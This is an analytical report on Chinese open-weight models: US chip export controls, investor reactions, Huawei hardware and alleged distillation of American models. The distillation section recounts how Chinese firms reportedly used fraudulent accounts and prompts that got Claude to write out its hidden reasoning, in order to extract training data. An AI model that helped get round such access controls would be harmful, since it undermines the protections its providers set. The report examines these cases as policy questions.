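Nvidia sells chips, which customers still need when they run a free model. According to Hugging Face, by March 2026 Nvidia had become the strongest contributor of open models among the big technology companies. Its Nemotron models are among the best-known American open models. Reflection AI, an American start-up, has made open models its main business. It publishes the Beam model and has announced a data centre partnership in South Korea, where the government wants alternatives to foreign-controlled AI.

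Meta, which once led in open-weight models with Llama, has partly moved away from them and now sells access to its Muse Spark models through an API. However, Reuters lists Meta's Muse Glimmer among American open-weight models.

The same commercial interests are visible in lobbying. On 24 July 2026, three days before K3's weights came out, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models broadly. Idah's *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* also lists Hugging Face, Mistral and the start-up investor Y Combinator as signatories. Nearly 200 American start-ups also opposed broad restrictions, arguing that these would make AI more expensive and strengthen the large closed labs.

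Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban but called for stricter testing of dangerous models, tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). These measures could reduce competition for Anthropic, and free models likewise help companies that sell chips, cloud computing or software built on the models. The Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz also signed the letter, and people from both helped write the two OpenRouter studies. These interests are a reason to check their evidence on prices and adoption against other sources, though they do not make their arguments wrong.

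### Do free Chinese models threaten American AI investment?

Chinese open models might also make it harder for American companies to finance data centres and chips. The argument has four premises:

1. Frontier labs have promised to spend far more on computing power than they earn.
2. Free Chinese models take customers from the labs or force them to cut prices.
3. As a result, the labs earn too little to meet their commitments.
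4. Investors notice this and stop financing the expansion.

#### Large commitments

The first premise is true, at least for Anthropic. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, came to $895.4 billion at the end of September. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Hürriyet Daily News gives a lower figure of at least $417 billion, or about six years of revenue, apparently because it leaves out contracts that Anthropic could still cancel.

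Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the company lists this as a risk if growth slows. Anthropic has time to adjust, however, because it had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing, by Zvi's reading, and the listing in November raised another $91 billion.

#### Lower prices and total revenue

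The second premise is partly true. Chinese models have taken over much of the cheap work on OpenRouter and Vercel and probably contributed to the price cuts. The third doesn't follow automatically, because customers may buy more when prices fall:

revenue = price per token × tokens sold.

If the price per token falls by 90%, customers must buy ten times as many tokens to keep revenue the same. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks AI use is growing fast enough that total spending could withstand a cut of that size. On Vercel's platform, spending rose 37% in July while the average price per token fell, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

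But AI spending could double and OpenAI and Anthropic could still miss their targets if hosts of Chinese models win most of the new work. Anthropic's revenue shows that this had not happened by September 2026, but a 13-year commitment requires growth to continue for much longer.

Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, as the frontier labs allege, their progress depends partly on American spending. If competition from Chinese models caused that spending to collapse, Chinese progress would slow too, though the labs' investors would still have lost their money.

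#### What investors said

Investors have blamed Chinese models for falls in share prices several times. In January 2025, DeepSeek's low reported training cost set off a $1 trillion selloff. Shares recovered as demand for AI rose, and the Barron's article *A year after the DeepSeek crash* (2026) concludes that investors were wrong to think expensive chips were becoming obsolete.

The worry returned in June 2026 with GLM-5.2. A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies called it another DeepSeek moment, and Deutsche Bank wrote that DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to Fable 5 in about 90% of everyday uses for 1.5% of the cost. But a report that OpenAI might delay its stock market listing immediately triggered that week's fall in AI stocks, according to 鉅亨網's *美股AI股再遇「DeepSeek時刻」*.

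The clearest case was Moonshot's launch of K3 in July. An index of American chip companies fell 10% in a week. Mint's *China’s moonshot AI adds to chip investors’ worries* reports that the launch worsened an existing sell-off, and quotes a strategist who blamed crowded, heavily leveraged positions in technology shares.

Investors gave different reasons for the larger sell-off in autumn. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) emphasises debt, rising costs, new tariffs, inflation and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which made restrictions on data centres more likely. AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) adds the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, who soon returned. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* also focuses on spending and debt. Neither AFP nor Reuters mentions competition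 from Chinese models.

Doubts about whether AI spending will pay off can include fears of cheap competitors, even when investors don't name them. Hürriyet Daily News included open models and falling prices among the threats to Anthropic around the time of the company's listing. But Yu and Hsu report in *China's $1.7 trillion AI rout* that three Chinese technology indexes lost a combined $1.7 trillion in value after the end of June and were down for the year while the main American indexes were still up. Chinese AI shares should have done relatively well if investors had mainly feared that Chinese developers would take the American labs' business.

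Open models also threaten chip companies less than they threaten the frontier labs. An American host that runs K3 on Nvidia chips is still Nvidia's customer, even if Anthropic loses the work. Chip sales would fall if efficient models reduced the total computing that customers buy, but that total grew after the panic of January 2025.

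## Whether chip export controls have slowed Chinese open models

American export controls have probably slowed the development of Chinese open models, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia that they couldn't buy at home. The United States has now restricted these rentals, and people close to two of the main developers expect delays.

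### The controls from 2022 to May 2026

BIS, the US export control office, introduced the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips with both high computing speed and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. BIS closed this gap a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it replaced the connection speed criterion with performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because buyers had been routing chips through third countries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS said both rounds were meant to restrict China's access to advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

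Nvidia then designed the less powerful H20 for the Chinese market. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports. Within weeks, the Chinese government was warning companies not to buy the chip, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

In January 2026, BIS began considering licences for the H200, a much more powerful chip, case by case. A laboratory in the United States must first test the chips, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The rule in the Federal Register (2026) also limits shipments of a product to China to half the amount American customers receive, and requires buyers to keep unauthorised users from logging in remotely. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that the US government takes 25% of each sale through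 a tariff.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. A seller needs one to supply H100s to Alibaba's Singapore office, for example. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. Exporters had become unsure of it after BIS stopped enforcing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Operators of existing data centres did not have to stop using their chips.

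### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs an export licence if they know that the centre will give Chinese companies remote use of a "significant" amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP):

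TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

In an example from Gomsa (2026), a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800. The threshold of 12 million TPP therefore equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at 16 bits. That is roughly 750 H100s, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Only about 330 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at about 36,000 TPP each, are needed to reach the threshold.

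Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an increased risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, except between approved companies.

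The effect of the rule depends on who uses the chips and for what:

- A Norwegian data centre buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to Moonshot. It now needs a licence, although it didn't need one to buy the chips.
- Two data centres in Malaysia each rent 500 H100s to Moonshot. If they share workloads over a network, BIS counts them as one, and together they exceed the threshold. If they are not linked, each stays below it.
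- ByteDance rents 5,000 chips in Thailand only to recommend videos on TikTok. The operator can use an exemption for commercial recommender systems if it files a notice with BIS. It would need a licence if ByteDance also used the chips to train its chatbot.

A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting from many unconnected data centres. This might work for answering users' requests, but chips that train one large model have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the data centres for this purpose could bring them under the rule.

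Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), so the rule could be strict or lenient in practice.

Lawyers also disagree about whether renting was ever legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether that included selling such an entity computing time. BIS now says it did. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this claim contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not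 subject to export controls. BIS had also supported a bill to give it the power to control such services. A data centre operator could therefore argue in court that BIS has gone beyond its authority.

### Buying, renting and smuggling chips

Chinese developers can buy foreign chips under the export rules, rent them abroad, smuggle them into China or use Chinese chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 rule. Legal purchases have since been less important for training, and China had received only limited shipments of H200s by November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

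Renting chips in overseas data centres became popular among Chinese companies after 2023. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers.

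Shortly before the November rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A centre with 10,000 H100s could still have rented 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times BIS's threshold. The BIS rule has had a quicker effect. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia and has been looking for capacity in Europe, though the same threshold applies there. The research company SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

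Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Mint reported that banned chips worth $1 billion entered China in the few months after April 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. The two estimates cover different periods, but they imply very different rates of smuggling.

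The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia and rents computing power to Chinese customers. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into whether chips went on to China, and Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips.

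Whether this is smuggling depends on where the chips are. If they are in Malaysia and Chinese customers log in to them, Megaspeed is renting out computing power, which it could do fairly openly until November. Moving them to Shanghai would be smuggling. Nvidia's sales records would look the same in either case, so investigators have to inspect the data centres.

### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. They are already useful for inference, which means running a finished model, but are less proven for training. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* compares Huawei's current chip with Nvidia's GB200, mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model:

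| Measure | Ascend 950DT as a share of GB200 |
|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed at 8 bits | 17% |
| Speed of reading from memory | 50% |
| Processing prompts | 33% |
| Writing answers | About 30% |
| Revenue per hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices | 37% |

The Huawei chip performs better at inference than one would expect from its arithmetic speed. To generate each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights and stored data about the earlier text from memory, so it often spends more time reading than calculating. In training, it can process many tokens at once after each read, so arithmetic speed matters more.

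On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its software for running models on Ascend chips. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that the software already handles large-scale traffic for V4.1-Flash. Other Chinese developers can now use it instead of writing their own, which reduces the advantage Nvidia gets from its CUDA programming platform.

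DeepSeek also plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, which cites Bloomberg. At about 8,300 TPP each, the chips would total 1.3 billion TPP, 110 times the threshold in the November rule. But DeepSeek does not intend to train models on them at first.

In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use, Semafor reported. DeepSeek and Huawei have since jointly developed chip programming tools. Huawei expects customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

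Some companies have already trained specific models on Huawei chips. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* names Z.ai and DeepSeek among them. This is weaker evidence than training a flagship model entirely on Chinese chips, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers the real benchmark. Training a smaller model takes fewer chips and less time, so a chip is less likely to fail during the run. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for showing that Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

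### How much computing power a flagship needs

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter and token, this took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, including the final stages. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, that costs $5.6 million. This figure covers only the final training run, though many people took it for the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

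MiniMax's work on its M4 model shows how much computing can be missed by counting only the final training run. According to *MiniMax创始人复盘过去一年* (Liu, 2026), the company's founder, Yan Junjie, said it spent two months using around 10,000 chips to train 30 to 40 models or run experiments. That comes to about 14 million chip-hours, five times the total for DeepSeek's V3, all of it after M4 had been trained on text.

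The largest Chinese training runs are probably around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times V3's. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would reach that level with 32 trillion training tokens, although this token count is an assumption. The time such a run takes is

training time = training compute ÷ (peak speed × share of peak speed achieved).

V3's training hours imply that DeepSeek achieved about 35% of the H800's peak 16-bit speed. The table assumes the same percentage for every cluster.

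| Cluster | Run the size of V3 | Run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| November threshold, about 750 H100s | 145 days | 2.4 years |
| Ten times the threshold | 15 days | 88 days |
| 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | 1.3 days | 8 days |

A Chinese company could therefore still train another V3 in about five months on a rented cluster just below the threshold, but training a rival to K3 there would take too long to be useful. Training at 8 bits could roughly halve both times, but the K3 rival would still take about a year, which is too long when new flagships appear every few months.

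The last row is unrealistic because 160,000 chips would not work together as efficiently as DeepSeek's much smaller H800 cluster did. But even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, the large run would take less than three months. If DeepSeek gets its Inner Mongolia data centre and still can't train a flagship model there, the cause will probably be software, memory or reliability rather than arithmetic speed.

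### Do good Chinese models show that the controls failed?

Critics of the controls often point to the quality of Chinese models:

1. The United States restricted chips to slow the development of advanced AI in China.
2. Chinese companies have nevertheless built models that are only months behind the frontier.
3. They could not have done this if the controls had worked.
4. Therefore, the controls failed.

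The first two premises are broadly true, but testing the third requires comparing Chinese companies' progress with what they would have achieved without the controls. Moonshot's K3 was 4.4 months behind on Epoch AI's index, but its score alone can't show whether the controls slowed the company. With unlimited access to Nvidia chips, Moonshot might have been two months behind, ahead, or in the same position.

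Statements by the companies are better evidence, though companies may exaggerate their difficulties to excuse a weak product or make a good one look more impressive. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint.

Timing also weakens the third premise. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, thirteen months after the rule that banned new sales of the H800, but the company could keep using the chips it already had. V3 is therefore better evidence about the gap in the 2022 controls than about the rule that closed it. The November 2026 rule will likewise have little effect on models whose training was almost finished when it came out.

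Chips still matter when training becomes more efficient, though people sometimes cite efficiency as proof that they don't. If one company has eight times as many chips as another and both learn to train the same model with half the computing power, the first company still has eight times the capacity. Many efficient designs, such as DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, are public, so American companies can use them too. The company with fewer chips gains on its rival only if it keeps an improvement secret or if the improvement solves a problem the rival doesn't have.

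Enforcement was also weak. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, so its success partly reflects access to chips the controls were supposed to deny it. Penalties can take years. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegally shipping machines to China in 2021 and 2022.

American export controls before November 2026 largely failed in practice, because companies could avoid them for years. But a lack of chips could still slow Chinese developers, and a better-enforced rule might work.

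Benchmarks also don't measure all the damage from export controls, because developers need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. In July 2025, Moonshot admitted that Kimi K2 was extremely slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model because it feared similar problems, according to Mint. Open weights reduced the effect on users, since American companies could run the same models on Nvidia chips, but Moonshot lost the chance to sell that computing time itself.

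### Did the controls strengthen Chinese AI?

Others go further and argue that the controls backfired:

1. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have gone on using Nvidia's chips and software.
2. Shortages forced them to design more efficient models and adapt them to Chinese chips.
3. These improvements will last, and they will make China less dependent on American suppliers.
4. Therefore, the controls will strengthen Chinese AI in the long run.

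The Global Times opinion article *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei* makes this case. It cites Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who said outside pressure was pushing China towards self-reliance and thanked the United States. Global Times is a state newspaper, but companies have provided technical evidence for the second premise.

MiniMax's main constraint in building M4 for Huawei chips was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). Its engineers cut the data the model stores about earlier text to a quarter of its previous size and moved most of what remained to ordinary solid-state drives. A new version of the attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of earlier text, made the model 4.5 times faster at processing prompts and eight times faster at writing answers. Yan says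 M4's overall efficiency rose 55-fold in two months.

In MiniMax's tests, M4 on a Huawei chip produced three times as much text per second as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has 13% of the GB300's computing power. This doesn't mean the Huawei chip is faster, because the models also differ. M4 has 66 billion active parameters, while K3.1 appears to have about 104 billion, and M4 was designed to use little memory. But the comparison shows that a Chinese company can design a large model around the weaknesses of Chinese hardware.

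The first premise, that export controls push Chinese companies toward Chinese chips, is less certain, because the Chinese government wanted them to switch anyway. It discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H20 just after the United States had allowed sales again. Still, the controls helped the government persuade them. The United States had banned, allowed and restricted chips within a few months, which gave even companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to prepare an alternative.

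Companies also have reasons other than shortages to improve efficiency. American companies save money when a model needs fewer chips, and Mistral used mixture of experts without facing any export controls. Some of M4's techniques would also help on Nvidia hardware. Moving stored text to solid-state drives is probably most useful to a company that can't get enough fast memory, so the controls are a better explanation for that technique than for efficient design in general.

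The long-term argument depends mainly on whether Huawei's chips can train new flagship models as well as run them. If they can't, China will still need Nvidia for the most demanding work. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, whose export the United States restricts, could also limit Huawei. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could later make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. The controls could therefore slow Chinese models in 2027 and still help Huawei win customers that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

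The US government accepted part of the argument when it allowed H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The H200 has about twice the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so Chinese companies have good reason to want it. Each one they buy helps them train models now but may take a sale from Huawei. Nvidia similarly argued that the remote-access rule would backfire on the United States.

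### Delays in late 2026

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the one behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime. One of the two people said the new chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can hardly explain the initial delay, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing data centres another 90 days. The same person blamed the delay partly on American companies' measures against distillation.

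Moonshot would expect at least twelve months between major releases instead of six if it lost all access to overseas computing power, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. This person doubted that capacity in China could make up the difference and estimated that K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. This is a worst case, since BIS may still grant licences and Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

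MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December and hopes to publish the weights within weeks. It was the first major Chinese model to come out after the new rule. But MiniMax had finished the first stage of training almost two months earlier, so the launch doesn't show that developers can get around the rule.

Yan's explanation for MiniMax's earlier problems is only partly about chips. He told an audience in Shanghai that Chinese models had improved more slowly than foreign ones mainly because their base models were too small. His second reason was weaker reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. Larger models and more reinforcement learning both need more computing power. But Liu reports that Yan also blamed the company's organisation, because only one department had worked on language models when MiniMax developed M3, the predecessor of M4.

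MiniMax acknowledges that M4 is well behind the best models from outside China. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expects the American lead to grow in 2027. Moonshot's next release will be an early test of that forecast. Its next major model would be due in January 2027 on its old schedule, six months after K3. If Moonshot meets that date, the rule has probably had little effect on the model. A delay until the summer would be consistent with a shortage of chips, but measures against distillation could also cause one.

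## Distillation of American models

Anthropic has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to Chinese developers that were allegedly collecting training data. There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' outputs. It is much less certain how much of their progress comes from distillation.

### Ways to learn from a stronger model

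In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. A developer can use four kinds of output from the teacher:

| Output | How the student learns from it | Available through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | It learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token | No |
| Finished answers | It learns to predict the text of the answer | Yes |
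| Written reasoning | It also learns to predict the steps before the answer | Usually hidden or summarised |
| Grades | It attempts a task, and training favours the attempts the teacher scores highly | Yes |

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, described the version with full probabilities in 2015. At each point in a text, the student minimises

loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v),

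where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 7%, and the student learns both numbers. A student that sees only the finished answer learns just that "Canberra" came next.

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, points out that APIs don't expose the information this original method needs. The Chinese companies' alleged practice is closer to making synthetic data, the general term for training text generated by a model.

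Written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek tried to get around Claude's hidden reasoning by asking Claude to write out the thinking behind a completed response. Anthropic also says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

Distillation is different from copying a model's weights. A thief who copies the file has the whole model at once, whereas a distiller still needs a model of its own, chips and a training process. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't steal a model wholesale. Whether it is legitimate depends on who does it and why:

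- Google trains its small Gemini Flash models on the outputs of larger Gemini models. This is distillation, but Google owns both the teacher and the student.
- A university group trains a small model on Claude's answers for a research project. Toner says that people largely accept this as long as the model won't compete commercially with Claude.
- A Chinese company uses false accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers and trains a rival model on them. This is what the American companies object to.
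- A Chinese company secretly forwards its customers' questions to Claude and shows them Claude's answers as its own. This deceives the customers, but it becomes distillation only if the company also trains on the answers.

### The accusations of 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs from its models. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

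In a letter to senators in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. It counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a longer report that named seven companies, including Xiaomi, MiniMax and SenseTime, which is best known for image recognition. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the other four, taken from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

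| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges overlap with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so the two figures can't be added. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days without telling those customers.

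The US government made similar accusations. In a memo of 23 April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the start-up StepFun. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that the six companies had been extracting capabilities since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies did not allege that Beijing had ordered the campaigns.

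CyberScoop's article on the advisory, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, lists xAI's Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and another model. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, six months after the original R1, so DeepSeek can only have used it for later models. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3's final training run leaves out the cost of distilled data.

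### Denials and the quality of the evidence

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. In July Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Moonshot was denying that distillation explains K3's performance, but not necessarily that it had ever used Claude's outputs.

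OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's or Anthropic's logs. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that saw the same activity confirmed some of the findings.

Even if Anthropic identified the right companies, its counts may include uses other than distillation. It reports that one reseller mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts, and that Alibaba also used Claude to build internal software. Building software this way breaks Anthropic's rules on access from China but may not involve collecting training data.

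The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, whose journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements. They concluded that Chinese developers train models on answers from ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Ограничения США и защита OpenAI и Anthropic затормозили разработку ИИ-моделей в Китае* (2026). The Business Times reports that a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations also told Reuters the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. This source is anonymous but has no obvious reason to help Moonshot's American competitors.

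### How much capability does distillation explain?

The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". If this is also meant to explain how good the models are, it requires four things to be true:

1. Chinese companies collected large amounts of output from American models.
2. They used much of it for training.
3. The training made their models substantially better.
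4. They could not have achieved the same improvement as quickly in another way.

#### The volume of data

Interconnects estimated the size of the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns from February by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. It compared them with Olmo 3, an American open model whose developers used about 20 billion tokens of example answers in post-training. The next table extends the estimate to the September figures. It adds a lower assumption of 1,000 tokens per exchange, because the advisory refers to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges.

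| Alleged exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February: 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February: 16.4 million | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| Four companies, September: 189.5 million | 190 billion | 1.9 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

Most of these totals are large for post-training, which takes tens or hundreds of billions of tokens for a model like Olmo 3. They are smaller than the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. Distillation could therefore have supplied much of the data that taught models to use tools or write code, but not most of the text from which they learned language and general knowledge.

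Interconnects wrote in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. The alleged number for two weeks in July was about 80 times higher, so that may not be true of DeepSeek's later models. Developers throw away many of the answers they collect, and agents often send the same text to the model repeatedly, so there is less useful training data than any of these totals.

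#### What experiments have found

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on step-by-step solutions from three commercial models. The figures are percentages of correct answers on two mathematics tests.

| Training | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Solutions from Gemini | 51.8 | 12.1 |
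| Solutions from Claude | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Solutions from GPT | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The written steps helped greatly on school problems, but on harder ones they added at most five points to the gain from questions and answers alone. Part of the jump on GSM8K probably came from learning to write out steps at all, which Chinese flagship models can already do. The experiment shows that distillation can work very well, but it doesn't show how much distillation would improve a model the size of Kimi K3.

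More data from a better teacher model doesn't always improve the student model. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most students improved after distillation, but on some tasks at least one did worse than before. Chinese researchers therefore still need skill to choose and combine the data.

Reinforcement learning further limits the role of distillation, because the student model has to generate its own attempts at the tasks. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in such training. An American model can still supply the tasks and grade the results.

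#### What the companies would have done otherwise

Chinese developers could produce more synthetic data with their own models, but this would use chips they need for other work. Interconnects describes an API as a shortcut to more computing power, because the provider's chips generate the data, but doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. Toner likewise thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they trail American companies so closely, and warns against assuming that their progress comes only from theft.

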